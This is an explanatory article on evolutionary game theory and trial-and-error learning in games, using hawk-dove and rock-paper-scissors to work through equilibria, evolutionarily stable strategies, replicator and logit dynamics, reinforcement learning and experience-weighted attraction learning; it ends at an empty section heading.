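# Evolutionary game dynamics and trial-and-error learning in human strategy choice

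## Games, populations and what it means for play to settle

Evolutionary game dynamics is the study of how the mix of strategies in a group changes over time as successful strategies spread and unsuccessful ones decline. Biologists developed the theory in the 1970s to explain how animals fight. Economists later applied it to people who face similar situations repeatedly, such as commuters choosing a route to work or traders deciding whether to cheat. A related field, the theory of learning in games, starts with an individual who makes a choice, sees the result and adjusts. Researchers in both fields study whether people's behaviour settles down when they keep adjusting to one another, and if so, what it settles on.

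### Games and equilibria

A game, in the technical sense, is any situation in which what each person gets depends on what the others do. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash, in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*, defined it by its players, a finite set of pure strategies for each of them, and a payment to every player for each combination of strategies. For two players a table, the payoff matrix, holds all of this. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the player who chooses the row gets:

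| | against rock | against paper | against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A best response is a strategy that earns the most against what the others are doing, as paper does against rock. In a Nash equilibrium every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, so nobody gains by changing alone. The equilibrium is pure if each player uses one strategy for certain, and mixed if not. Rock-paper-scissors has no pure equilibrium, because whoever is not winning would rather have played something else. Its only equilibrium is mixed, with both players choosing each strategy with probability one third. Every choice then earns 0 on average, so neither player gains by changing.

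Against an opponent who plays rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each, a player also loses nothing by changing strategy, and can choose rock every time and still average 0. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994) point out in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, the record of a Nobel seminar, that a player in a mixed equilibrium always has other best replies like this, which makes such equilibria potentially unstable. Under the definition of equilibrium alone, players have no reason to keep to the right proportions, so if real people end up near them, some process of adjustment must bring them there.

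The hawk-dove game is about two contestants and one resource. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt. A dove retreats from a hawk and shares with another dove. The payoffs to the row player are:

| | against hawk | against dove |
|---|---|---|
| **hawk** | −0.5 | 2 |
| **dove** | 0 | 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives the general form. If the resource is worth V and an injury costs C, two hawks average (V − C)/2 and two doves get V/2 each. The numbers above use V = 2 and C = 3.

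This game has two pure equilibria, in which one contestant plays hawk and the other plays dove. Neither gains by switching, since the hawk's payoff would fall from 2 to 1 and the dove's from 0 to −0.5. (According to the encyclopedia entry, the game has no pure equilibria, but that is true only if both contestants must use the same strategy.) The game also has a mixed equilibrium, which is easiest to find by considering a population of players.

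### From two players to a population

Suppose that a large number of people meet in random pairs to play hawk-dove. The population state is the share using each strategy at a given moment, so here a single number will do: h, the share of hawks. A hawk meets another hawk with probability h and a dove with probability 1 − h, which gives these average payoffs:

- hawk: −0.5h + 2(1 − h) = 2 − 2.5h
- dove: 0h + 1(1 − h) = 1 − h

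The two payoffs are equal when 1.5h = 1, that is, when two thirds of the population play hawk. Hawks do better when there are fewer of them, averaging 1.5 at h = 0.2 while doves average 0.8. When there are more, doves do better, and at h = 0.9 a hawk averages −0.25 and a dove 0.1. The two-thirds mix is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the population, which Sandholm (2015), in *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, defines as a state in which every strategy in use has a payoff at least as high as every alternative. Such a state need not be good for the group. Everyone averages one third in this one, but would get 1 if all played dove.

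Payoff differences affect behavior only when people notice and respond to them. A revision rule (Sandholm's term is "revision protocol") specifies when a person reconsiders their strategy and what they then do. For example, a person might copy a randomly met person who is doing better, work out the best response to the current population state, or try strategies at random and keep those that do well. These rules require very different amounts of information and can lead to different outcomes. Under pure copying, a population of only doves stays that way because there is no hawk to copy, even though a lone hawk would earn 2 while everyone else earns 1. This state is a rest point of the process but not a Nash equilibrium.

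The outcome also depends on who meets whom. Suppose there are two groups, residents and newcomers, whose members meet only members of the other group, and both groups start at two thirds hawks. If slightly more residents turn hawk, dove becomes the better choice for newcomers. As newcomers switch to dove, hawk becomes more rewarding for residents. The groups therefore move away from the starting mix and towards one of the pure equilibria, in which one group always fights and the other always yields. This cannot happen within a single population, because its members are not divided into two groups.

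The same mathematics has a second reading, in which "two thirds hawk" describes one person's choice probabilities. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, consider both players who always do the same thing and players who randomise, and their equations do not distinguish the two. Telling them apart in data requires records of each person's choices, because a group of twenty people who always play hawk and ten who never do will produce about the same totals as thirty people who each play hawk two times in three. Friedman (1991), in *Evolutionary Games in Economics*, keeps to shares in a population on the grounds that the individual reading raises "deep issues regarding rationality". Much of the work on learning addresses those issues, since it studies how one person's probabilities change with experience.

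### From animal contests to human learning

The biological theory began with a puzzle about restraint. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer bucks hold back when an opponent turns and exposes its side. The accepted explanation was that unrestrained fighting would harm the species. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, doubted that selection between groups could do so much, and asked whether restraint might pay the individual. They programmed five fighting strategies and simulated 2,000 contests for each of the fifteen possible pairings, with 60 points for a win and −100 for a serious injury. Hawks did badly against each other, averaging −19.5. In a population of hawks, a "Mouse" that fled at the first dangerous blow averaged +19.5, so selection would favour Mouse and hawks would lose ground. (The simulation has no strategy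 named Dove.)

To state what they were looking for, Maynard Smith and Price introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS: a strategy, possibly mixed, that earns more than any rare alternative once nearly everyone uses it. Write u(a, b) for the average payoff of using a against b. A strategy s is an ESS if, for every other strategy t, one of two conditions holds:

1. u(s, s) > u(t, s), or
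2. u(s, s) = u(t, s) and u(s, t) > u(t, t).

Because the newcomer t is rare, it mostly meets s, so the first comparison usually determines the outcome. If that comparison is a tie, the outcome depends on the occasional meetings between two newcomers.

In hawk-dove, let s be the mix with two thirds hawk and let t play hawk with any other probability m. Against s, hawk and dove both earn one third, so t also earns one third and the first condition fails by a tie. The second condition holds because u(s, t) − u(t, t) = (2/3 − m)(1 − 1.5m) = 1.5(2/3 − m)², which is positive for every m other than two thirds. The mix is therefore an ESS. In rock-paper-scissors, the one-third mix is not an ESS. It and rock both earn 0 against rock, so selection does not remove a few rock players.

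Retaliator, a strategy in the 1973 simulation that fights conventionally until attacked, narrowly fails the tie-breaking condition. Maynard Smith and Price call it an ESS because no strategy did better against it, but Mouse did equally well. In their table, Retaliator and Mouse both average 29.0 whether they face each other or their own kind, so Retaliator does not meet the formal definition of an ESS given later in the article.

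In the biological theory, payoffs are offspring. In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (1974), Maynard Smith saw this as an advantage over human applications, because reproductive success measures everything in the same unit, while money and injury are hard to put on one scale. Applying the theory to people brings the difficulty back, and experimenters mostly deal with it by paying cash. Inheritance, the other biological ingredient, was easier to replace. Taylor and Jonker wrote down what is now called the replicator dynamic, an equation in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to its advantage over the population average. They remarked that the mechanism could be parents passing strategies to offspring or individuals switching to strategies that are doing well, and switching needs no births or deaths. *Nested replicator dynamics, nested logit choice, and similarity-based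 learning* (2024) derives the same equation in the now standard way, by assuming that people reconsider their strategy from time to time, meet someone at random and may copy what that person does.

Genetic selection has one simple, standard equation, but Friedman argues that learning and imitation do not, because the right equation depends on the context. His example is a used-car market in which buyers choose whether to inspect and sellers choose whether to be honest. When few buyers inspect, cheating is profitable. Widespread cheating makes inspection worthwhile, inspection makes honesty more profitable, and honesty makes inspection a waste of effort. In the mixed equilibrium, half the buyers inspect and half the sellers are honest. Friedman shows that this equilibrium may be stable or unstable depending on how people adjust, even if fitter strategies always gain on less fit ones.

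Nash came close to these ideas two decades before the biologists. Kuhn and colleagues quote at length from his unpublished dissertation, which contains what he called a "mass-action" interpretation of equilibrium. In it, large populations play a game repeatedly, without needing to understand it, and "accumulate empirical information" on how well each strategy does. They come to use only the best ones, so the average behaviour in the populations forms an equilibrium. Maynard Smith and Price did not know of this passage, and few others did. However, Nash assumes at the outset that each strategy has a stable average frequency. His argument therefore shows that people are at an equilibrium if play has settled and they have learned which strategies work best, but it does not show whether play will settle.

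### Four things play can do

Play may settle at a point, meaning that the population state approaches some value and stays there, as when a hawk-dove population reaches two thirds hawks. The share of the population using each strategy, or the probability with which a person chooses it, then stops changing. Individuals can still switch strategies, provided that equal numbers join and leave each one, and a person who randomises will keep changing choices.

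A weaker possibility is that only the time average settles. In Friedman's car market, under the replicator dynamic, the shares of inspecting buyers and honest sellers circle the mixed equilibrium forever. Let q be the share of honest sellers. The logarithm of the odds that a buyer inspects changes at the rate 1 − 2q. Those odds return to their starting value after a full cycle, so 1 − 2q averages zero over the cycle and q averages one half. Honesty keeps rising and falling, and a buyer who knew the phase of the cycle could profit from it, but an observer who saw only the averages would conclude that the market was in equilibrium.

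Play in that market also repeats a cycle, so the two descriptions can both be true. When play repeats a loop at a steady pace, its average settles, although under some revision rules that average may not be an equilibrium. If the laps keep getting longer, the average may keep swinging too. In 1974 the biologist Maynard Smith reported a computer simulation of a three-strategy game with no ESS, in which the population cycled without reaching an equilibrium. Cycles differ in how they respond to a small disturbance. In the car market, each starting point has its own loop, and a small disturbance moves the market permanently to a different one. A limit cycle is a closed path that nearby paths approach, so play returns to it after a small disturbance.

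Finally, play may be chaotic. Sandholm presents examples in which the population state follows a deterministic equation but never repeats, and two populations that start almost alike soon diverge. Irregular data are weak evidence of chaos, however, because a dozen people choosing partly by chance can also produce them.

Which of these outcomes people produce depends on the rules they follow, which researchers study in several ways. A proof can establish where a given rule leads in every game of some class, but not whether anyone uses that rule. When they lack a proof, researchers simulate, counting how often a rule settles across many randomly generated games, and the count depends on how they draw the games. Laboratory experimenters set the payoffs, so they know where the equilibria lie. In *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011) had people play hawk-dove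 in continuous time for 120 seconds a period. Play converged closely to the mixed equilibrium in a single population and moved clearly towards a pure one when the same people played in two populations, as expected from the argument about residents and newcomers. Many individual rules could produce group results like these. Researchers try to identify the rule by fitting statistical models to recorded choices, but quite different rules often imply similar behaviour. Field data from markets, lotteries and board games show people who play for their own reasons, sometimes with years of practice, but researchers often have to estimate the payoffs.

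## From individual revision rules to equations for a population

A revision rule describes what one person does. The equation for the population state comes from counting the people who switch to each strategy over a short time and subtracting those who leave it. Sandholm sets up the count by giving everyone an imaginary alarm clock that rings at random times, independently of everyone else's. People reconsider only when their clock rings, and they respond to current payoffs without forecasting. These two assumptions support each other, because if most people are not about to switch, strategies with high payoffs now will probably still have high payoffs soon.

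Let xᵢ be the share of people using strategy i, uᵢ the average payoff of i in the current population state, and rᵢⱼ the rate at which someone using i switches to j. Then:

- rate of change of xᵢ = (sum over j of xⱼrⱼᵢ) − (sum over j of xᵢrᵢⱼ)

The first sum is the flow of people into strategy i and the second is the flow out. Different revision rules give different switching rates r, and so different equations.

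### Copying people who do better

Suppose that people whose clocks ring each meet someone at random and compare payoffs. They copy the other person only if that person earns more, and with a probability proportional to the gain. Sandholm credits this rule, pairwise proportional imitation, to Dirk Helbing and Karl Schlag. Write [a]₊ for a when a is positive and 0 otherwise. The chance of meeting someone who uses j is xⱼ, so rᵢⱼ = xⱼ[uⱼ − uᵢ]₊. The replicator dynamic follows in four steps:

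1. People switch from j to i at the rate xᵢxⱼ[uᵢ − uⱼ]₊, and from i to j at the rate xᵢxⱼ[uⱼ − uᵢ]₊.
2. At most one of the two brackets is positive, so the inflow minus the outflow is xᵢxⱼ(uᵢ − uⱼ), whichever strategy pays better.
3. Adding this up over all j gives xᵢ times (the sum of xⱼuᵢ minus the sum of xⱼuⱼ).
4. The shares add up to one, so the first sum is just uᵢ. The second is the population's average payoff, ū. The rate of change is therefore xᵢ(uᵢ − ū).

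In the hawk-dove population with 20% hawks, the average payoff is 1.5 for hawks and 0.8 for doves, so a dove gains 0.7 by copying a hawk. Doves make up 80% of the population, and 20% of the people they meet are hawks, so the hawk share grows at the rate 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.112. The replicator formula gives the same rate, because the population's average payoff is 0.94 and 0.2 × (1.5 − 0.94) = 0.112.

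Schlag (1994), in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, gave a reason for people to copy in proportion to the gain instead of copying anyone who did better. He considered someone who knows only the range of possible payoffs, their own last choice and payoff, and those of one other person. He looked for rules that, if nobody else changed, would never lower the average payoff from one round to the next, whatever the game and whatever the others were doing. Copying anyone who did better fails this test because a single payoff depends partly on luck.

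The hawk-dove game shows how copying whoever did better can reduce the share of the better strategy. A hawk that meets a dove gets 2, which is more than any dove ever gets, and a hawk that meets a hawk gets −0.5, which is less than any dove gets. A hawk compared with a dove therefore comes out ahead with probability 1 − h, where h is the share of hawks. If people always copy whoever did better, that share rises when h is below one half and falls when h is above one half. At h = 0.6 the share falls, even though hawks average 0.5 and doves only 0.4. Copying in proportion to the gain corrects this by giving more weight to wins by larger margins. Averaged over all comparisons, the effect is exactly the difference in average payoffs.

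Schlag proved that every rule that passes the test is a form of imitation, in which people never switch to an action they have not just observed. Among the rules that raise payoffs fastest, proportional imitation is the only one in which people never copy someone who did worse. They copy someone who did better with a probability equal to the gain divided by the range of possible payoffs. The range in hawk-dove is 2.5, so a dove that got 0 and sees a hawk that got 2 would copy it with probability 0.8. Schlag also found an equally good rule for people who cannot see others' payoffs. They are more likely to reconsider the further their own payoff is below the maximum, and if they reconsider, they copy whomever they meet.

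Both rules lead to the replicator dynamic, and so do several others that *Part V. Agent-based models vs ODE models* lists, including one in which people play a single random opponent before comparing payoffs. An observer therefore could not tell which rule people used just from seeing the population follow the replicator path. The rules can still differ in how often individuals switch strategies. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (2024) gives the example of a majority vote among many players, where everyone's average payoff is the same but individual payoffs differ. People would keep switching if they compared single results, but never if they compared averages.

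### Reinforcing one's own choices

The same equation also describes a person who learns without copying anyone. In 1973 the economist John Cross adapted a rule from the psychologist Robert Bush and the statistician Frederick Mosteller for how experience changes choice probabilities. Here xᵢ is the probability that one person chooses i, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. If the person chooses i and earns v, then xᵢ rises by εv(1 − xᵢ) and the probability of every other choice j falls by εvxⱼ. The step size ε scales the change from each round. Any positive payoff makes the choice that earned it more likely, and a higher payoff increases its probability more.

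The expected change in xᵢ over one round has two parts:

1. With probability xᵢ the person chooses i, and xᵢ then rises by εuᵢ(1 − xᵢ) on average.
2. With probability xⱼ the person chooses some other j, and xᵢ then falls by εuⱼxᵢ on average.
3. Together these give εxᵢ times (uᵢ − xᵢuᵢ − the sum of xⱼuⱼ over the other choices).
4. The last two terms make up the person's own average payoff, ū, so the expected change is εxᵢ(uᵢ − ū).

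We can check this in hawk-dove by adding 0.5 to each payoff and dividing by 2.5, so that all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Against a population with 20% hawks, hawk then averages 0.8 and dove 0.52. For someone who plays hawk 20% of the time, hawk rounds add an average of 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 × ε = 0.128ε to the probability of playing hawk, and dove rounds subtract 0.8 × 0.52 × 0.2 × ε = 0.0832ε. The net change is 0.0448ε. Apart from ε, this is the replicator speed of 0.112 times 0.4, because dividing the payoffs by 2.5 multiplies the differences between them by 0.4.

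Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved that the learning process approaches the replicator dynamic as its steps become smaller and more frequent. A working-paper version covers a broader class of reinforcement rules, not all of which have this limit. Some also produce a tendency towards probability matching, in which people choose options in proportion to how often each succeeds instead of settling on the best one.

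When two people who both learn by Cross's rule play each other, each has their own probabilities and faces the other's, so the matching equation is the replicator dynamic for two separate populations. In hawk-dove, such a pair therefore corresponds to the residents and newcomers, who move towards one side fighting and the other yielding, and not to the single population that settles at two thirds hawks.

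### How long the equations hold

Both derivations describe expected changes, but actual changes are partly random. In a large population the randomness mostly averages out. If each person independently plays hawk with probability 0.2, the share of hawks has a standard deviation of about 0.12 among 12 people and 0.004 among 10,000. Sandholm presents a theorem by the mathematician Thomas Kurtz showing that, for any length of time and any margin of error, a large enough population will almost certainly stay within that margin of the equation's path for that long. Schlag proved a similar result for his own model, in which the variance of the next round's shares shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of people of each type.

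For a single learner, small steps average out randomness as a large population does. With steps of size ε, covering a fixed time T in the equation takes T/ε rounds. The random part of each round's change has a variance of at most about ε², so the total variance is at most about Tε, which goes to zero as ε does.

This argument fails if ε stays fixed while time increases without limit. Suppose someone plays hawk 20% of the time against a population held at 20% hawks. Hawk is the better choice, and the replicator dynamic would take its probability to 1. But each time the person plays dove, the probability of hawk is multiplied by about 1 − 0.52ε (treating dove's payoff as always equal to its average). It may shrink so fast that the person never plays hawk again. The chance of this is the product of 1 − 0.2(1 − 0.52ε)ⁿ over n = 0, 1, 2, and so on, which is about 44% for ε = 0.5 and only about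 0.03% for ε = 0.05. A learner with ε = 0.05 will therefore follow the equation well for a long time, but could still end up always playing dove.

Ianni, in *Learning Strict Nash Equilibrium Through Reinforcement*, points out that players using Cross's rule may not fully learn a strict equilibrium, one where deviating would make them worse off, even when they have almost learned it. Izquierdo (2008), in *Expected Motion in 2x2 Symmetric Games Played by Reinforcement Learners*, gives a similar warning about the Bush–Mosteller rule. Expected motion is a good guide to the early phase of learning when steps are small, but it can be misleading about where learning ends.

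Steps that shrink over time help, though not always. Under a rule that the economists Ido Erev and Alvin Roth made popular, people keep a running total of what each choice has earned and pick choices in proportion to the totals. Each new payoff matters less as the totals grow. Brian Arthur's variant also rescales the totals every round so that their sum grows by a fixed amount C. *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning* (Hopkins and Posch, 2003) compares the two rules in a game where one strategy pays 2 and the other 1, whatever the opponent does. The expected motion of both rules is a form of the replicator dynamic. Yet when C is below 1, there is a positive probability that at least one player gets stuck on the worse strategy under Arthur's rule, but not under the Erev–Roth rule. The equation alone therefore cannot determine where a learner ends up, and proofs about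 the long run have to analyze the random process itself.

Large steps can prevent a process from settling even without randomness. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, studied two-strategy congestion games, in which a strategy's payoff falls as more people choose it. They compared three processes that all become the replicator dynamic as steps shrink. Biological reproduction settled at any step size, while proportional imitation could settle, cycle or become chaotic, depending on the position of the equilibrium. Exponential weights, in which people choose each strategy with probability proportional to the exponential of ε times its total payoff so far, always became unstable with large enough steps, and nearly always chaotic.

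Copying does not have this problem in hawk-dove. Near the equilibrium, each round multiplies the population's distance from two thirds by 1 − ε/3. Schlag's rule corresponds to ε = 0.4, so the population closes about 13% of the remaining distance per round. Exponential weights gives the same factor but sets no upper limit on ε. Once ε exceeds 6, each round overshoots the equilibrium and leaves the population farther from it than before.

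### Responding to the whole population

Copying and reinforcement require very little information. Other rules assume that people know more about the game, about what others are doing, or both.

In fictitious play, a player keeps a tally of the opponent's past choices and plays the best reply to their average. Biggar and Shames (2025), in *Preference graphs*, trace the rule to George Brown in 1949 and call it the best-studied of all game dynamics. If an opponent has played hawk in 3 rounds out of 10, hawk would earn 1.25 on average and dove 0.7, so the player chooses hawk. The player needs to know their own payoff table and see the opponent's choices, but not know what the opponent earns. Each new choice changes the average less as the tally grows. One more hawk raises the share of hawk choices from 0.30 to 0.36 after 10 rounds, but by less than 0.001 after 1,000.

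After n rounds, the average moves 1/(n + 1) of the way towards the latest choice. Treating these shrinking fractions as small steps of time removes the slowdown and gives the best-response dynamic:

- rate of change of xᵢ = bᵢ − xᵢ

Here bᵢ is 1 if i is the best response to the current population state and 0 if not. (When several strategies tie, any mixture of them is a best response.) The equation describes people who revise at a steady rate and always switch to the strategy with the highest payoff at that moment. They must know exactly how the payoffs of all strategies rank. In hawk-dove, everyone who revises picks hawk when the hawk share is 0.666 and dove when it is 0.667, a difference that real people would hardly notice.

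The logit dynamic softens this. People who revise choose strategy i with a probability proportional to e^(λuᵢ), where λ is the precision:

- rate of change of xᵢ = e^(λuᵢ) / (sum over j of e^(λuⱼ)) − xᵢ

At λ = 0 people choose at random, and as λ grows their choices approach the best response. Sandholm shows that the formula also arises if people pick the option that seems best, but random disturbances with a double exponential distribution shift the payoffs they perceive. People still need some idea of every strategy's payoff, but a small error in a payoff changes their choice probabilities only a little.

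In the Smith dynamic, people compare two strategies, as in proportional imitation. The difference is that they draw the alternative from a list of all the strategies and not from the people around them. The transport researcher M. J. Smith used this equation to study how drivers choose between routes. Removing the factor xⱼ from the imitation rule leaves rᵢⱼ = [uⱼ − uᵢ]₊, which gives:

- rate of change of xᵢ = (sum over j of xⱼ[uᵢ − uⱼ]₊) − xᵢ(sum over j of [uⱼ − uᵢ]₊)

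A driver following this rule needs to know only the travel times of the usual route and one alternative. If nobody is using the alternative, the driver can't learn its travel time by watching others and has to try it briefly or find out in some other way.

### The same population under four rules

Let g = 1 − 1.5h be the amount by which hawk's payoff exceeds dove's. The speeds below are changes in the hawk share per unit of time.

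| dynamic | speed when g is positive | h = 0 | h = 0.2 | h = 0.6 | h = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **replicator** | h(1 − h)g | 0 | 0.112 | 0.024 | 0 |
| **best response** | 1 − h | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| **Smith** | (1 − h)g | 1 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0 |
| **logit, λ = 2** | 1/(1 + e^(−λg)) − h | 0.88 | 0.60 | −0.05 | −0.17 |

When 20% of the population are hawks (h = 0.2), hawks earn 0.7 more than doves. Under the best-response dynamic, every dove who revises switches, so the hawk share grows at a rate equal to the doves' share, 0.8. Under the Smith dynamic, doves who revise switch at a rate of 0.7, which gives 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Under logit choice, 80.2% of those who revise choose hawk, and subtracting the 20% who were already hawks gives about 0.60. The replicator dynamic is much slower, at 0.112, because doves switch by copying hawks, and only one in five people they meet is a hawk.

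Comparisons between the rows depend partly on the choice of units. Doubling every payoff would double the replicator and Smith speeds but leave the best-response speed unchanged. How each speed changes as the share of hawks grows is more informative. The replicator dynamic is slow both when hawks are rare and when the payoff gap is small, and takes about 5.5 units of time to get from 20% to 60% hawks. The Smith dynamic takes 2.5 and the best-response dynamic 0.7. The best-response dynamic reaches the equilibrium of two thirds hawks after 0.875 units, while the other two keep getting closer to it without reaching it.

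The logit population never gets as far as 60%. At two thirds hawks the two strategies pay the same, so people who revise choose each with probability one half, and the hawk share falls. The population comes to rest where the choice probability equals the current share:

- h = 1/(1 + e^(−2(1 − 1.5h)))

At h = 0.57 the payoff gap is 0.145 and the right-hand side is 0.572, so the solution is very close to 0.57. Hawk must still have a slightly higher payoff there, because people with limited precision choose it more than half the time only if it has an advantage. With λ = 10 the resting point rises to 0.63, and it approaches two thirds as precision increases further.

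Experimenters call these resting points quantal response equilibria. In hawk-dove, a laboratory group that settled near 57% hawks could be following the logit dynamic exactly without being at the Nash equilibrium. An experiment with equal-payoff rock-paper-scissors cannot distinguish the logit resting point from the Nash equilibrium, because by symmetry both are one third of each strategy.

### What copying cannot do

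In the table's first column, where nobody plays hawk, the replicator speed is 0 while the other three speeds are close to 1. The doves have no hawk to copy, so they keep playing dove. Every other state in which everyone plays the same strategy is also a rest point of the replicator dynamic. Cross's rule has the same limitation, since a person whose probability of choosing hawk is exactly 0 will never play it and so never learn its payoff.

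Sandholm argues that such states are poor predictions when they are not Nash equilibria. They are unstable, so even a few hawks will move the population away from them. This can be slow under the replicator dynamic, which takes about 5.9 units of time to go from one hawk in a thousand to 20% hawks, compared with 0.22 under the best-response dynamic. In a finite population that compares payoffs from single meetings, chance can eliminate the last hawk or the last dove, and copying cannot bring that strategy back.

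A little independent experimentation removes the problem. If people draw an alternative from the full list of actions 1% of the time and copy otherwise, an all-dove population starts to move at a speed of 0.01, and only Nash equilibria remain as rest points. Schlag's criterion rules out such experimentation because an action the person has not just seen someone use might turn out to be worse, but this caution also keeps the population from discovering better actions.

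### Experience-weighted attraction learning

Reinforcement learners respond to what their choices have earned, and players using fictitious play respond to what they believe about their opponents. In 1999 Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho combined the two approaches in a single model, experience-weighted attraction (EWA) learning. Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017), in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, give a version with two quantities that players update after every round. Each strategy i has an attraction Qᵢ, a score for how good it seems, and N measures the weight of accumulated experience. With πᵢ for what strategy i earned in the latest round, or would have earned if chosen, the equations are:

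- choice: probability of i = e^(λQᵢ(t)) / (sum over j of e^(λQⱼ(t)))
- experience: N(t + 1) = (1 − α)(1 − κ)N(t) + 1
- attraction: Qᵢ(t + 1) = [(1 − α)N(t)Qᵢ(t) + wᵢπᵢ(t + 1)] / N(t + 1)

The weight wᵢ is 1 for the strategy the player actually chose and δ for the others. Apart from the starting values of Q and N, the model has four parameters:

- **δ, the weight on forgone payoffs.** At 0 players learn only from what they received. At 1 they give equal weight to what the other strategies would have paid.
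- **α, memory loss.** At 0 players forget nothing, and at 1 only the latest round counts.
- **κ, adding up or averaging.** At 1 attractions are running totals of payoffs, and at 0 they are averages.
- **λ, precision.** It works as in the logit dynamic, but applies to attractions instead of current payoffs. (Pangallo and colleagues call it β.)

Setting δ = 0 gives reinforcement learning. With κ = 1, N stays at 1 and the attraction of the chosen strategy becomes (1 − α)Qᵢ + πᵢ, a total that fades with time. With κ = 0, N levels off at 1/α and the attraction becomes (1 − α)Qᵢ + απᵢ, a moving average. (Cross's rule is a different kind of reinforcement, as it adjusts probabilities directly and has no attractions.)

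Setting δ = 1 and κ = 0 gives belief learning. Each attraction is then the average payoff its strategy would have earned against the opponent's past choices. This equals the strategy's payoff against the average of those choices, which is how a player who forms beliefs from them would evaluate it. If α is also 0, all past rounds count equally, and the player follows fictitious play as λ grows without limit. If α is 1, the player responds only to the opponent's last choice.

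With δ = 1, κ = 1 and α = 0, EWA becomes exponential weights, which adds λ times the payoff difference to the log odds of choosing hawk over dove each round. If λ is small, this approximates the replicator dynamic in small steps.

The same round can make a player more or less likely to switch strategies, depending on δ. Consider a player with both attractions at 0, N at 1, κ = 1 and λ = 2, who plays dove against another dove and gets 1. Hawk would have earned 2. With δ = 0, only dove gains attraction, and the probability of playing hawk next time falls from 50% to 12%. With δ = 1, hawk gains more attraction than dove, and the probability rises to 88% instead. With δ = 0.5, the two attractions are equal and the probability stays at 50%. The player needs to know what hawk would have earned unless δ = 0.

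## Proofs that learning settles

The equations in the last section give the direction in which a population moves at any moment. Whether it stops moving depends on both the game and the revision rule. Mathematicians have proved that in several broad classes of games the population stops, or at least its time average settles. Most of the proofs rely on a quantity that can only rise, or only fall, as people revise their choices.

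### Rest points, stability and Nash equilibrium

A rest point is stable if a population that starts close enough to it stays close. It is asymptotically stable if such a population also converges to it. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, list four facts about the replicator dynamic that game theorists call the folk theorem of evolutionary game theory:

1. Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point.
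2. Every strict Nash equilibrium is asymptotically stable.
3. If a population starts with every strategy in use and converges to some state, that state is a Nash equilibrium.
4. Every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium.

The third fact has a short proof. Suppose the population converges to a state where some strategy earns more than the average. Once the population is close to that state, the strategy's advantage stays above some positive constant c, so its share grows at least as fast as e^(ct). A share can't exceed 1, so no strategy can earn more than the average in the limiting state. The argument requires the strategy to have a positive share at the start, which is why it doesn't apply to a population of only doves. The folk theorem also holds for other forms of imitation, as long as strategies with higher payoffs always have higher growth rates.

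The converses are false. The all-dove state is a rest point but not a Nash equilibrium, and the mix with two thirds hawks is asymptotically stable but not a strict equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium can also be unstable. In a coordination game where two people get 1 if they make the same choice and 0 otherwise, an even split is an equilibrium, but a few extra people on one side make that side more attractive, and the population moves away from the split.

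The folk theorem also does not establish that a population converges, since its third fact applies only if it does. An ESS is always asymptotically stable under the replicator dynamic, but a state can attract nearby states without being an ESS. *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes a three-strategy game in which a mix of all three does this, although the only ESS is for everyone to play the first strategy. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that with two separate populations, only strict equilibria are asymptotically stable, so no mixed equilibrium can be. That is why Friedman's car market circles its equilibrium under the replicator dynamic instead of approaching it.

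### Potential games

A potential game has a single function f of the population state that changes at a rate equal to the payoff difference uᵢ − uⱼ when people move from strategy j to strategy i. Potential games include congestion games, games in which both players always get the same payoff, and all games with two strategies and one population. In hawk-dove, the function is f = h − 0.75h², and its slope, 1 − 1.5h, is hawk's payoff advantage over dove.

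Under the replicator dynamic, f rises along every path:

1. As the population state changes, f changes at a rate equal to the sum of uᵢ times the rate of change of xᵢ.
2. The replicator dynamic makes this the sum of xᵢuᵢ(uᵢ − ū).
3. The sum of xᵢ(uᵢ − ū) is zero, because ū is the average payoff. Subtracting ū times that sum therefore changes nothing, and leaves the sum of xᵢ(uᵢ − ū)².
4. This is the variance of payoffs across the population. It is never negative, and it is zero only if all strategies in use earn the same, which makes the state a rest point.

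Since f has a maximum, its rate of increase cannot stay above any positive number forever, so the population must approach the set of rest points. In a hawk-dove population with 20% hawks, the payoff variance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.7² = 0.0784. The slope of f there is 0.7 and the hawk share grows at 0.112, so f rises at 0.7 × 0.112 = 0.0784, which equals the variance.

A rise in f need not make anyone better off. In hawk-dove, the average payoff falls as hawks spread through a population of doves. When both players always get the same payoff, f is half the average payoff, so the average does rise, but the population may still settle at a poor equilibrium. Suppose two people each get 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B and 0 otherwise. Then f peaks where everyone chooses A, has a lower peak where everyone chooses B, and is lowest where one third choose A. A population that starts with 30% choosing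 A ends up with everyone choosing B.

The result does not depend much on how people revise their strategies. *Stable Games and their Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sandholm, 2009) points out that f rises under any dynamic in which growth rates and payoffs are positively correlated whenever the population is moving. The best-response and Smith dynamics meet this condition, but the logit dynamic does not, since it moves the population away from the peak of f at two thirds hawks. It increases a slightly different function, f minus 1/λ times the sum of xᵢ log xᵢ. The extra term favors a more even mix of strategies, and with λ = 2 it moves the peak in hawk-dove from two thirds to about 57% hawks, the resting point found earlier.

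### Games with an ESS that uses every strategy

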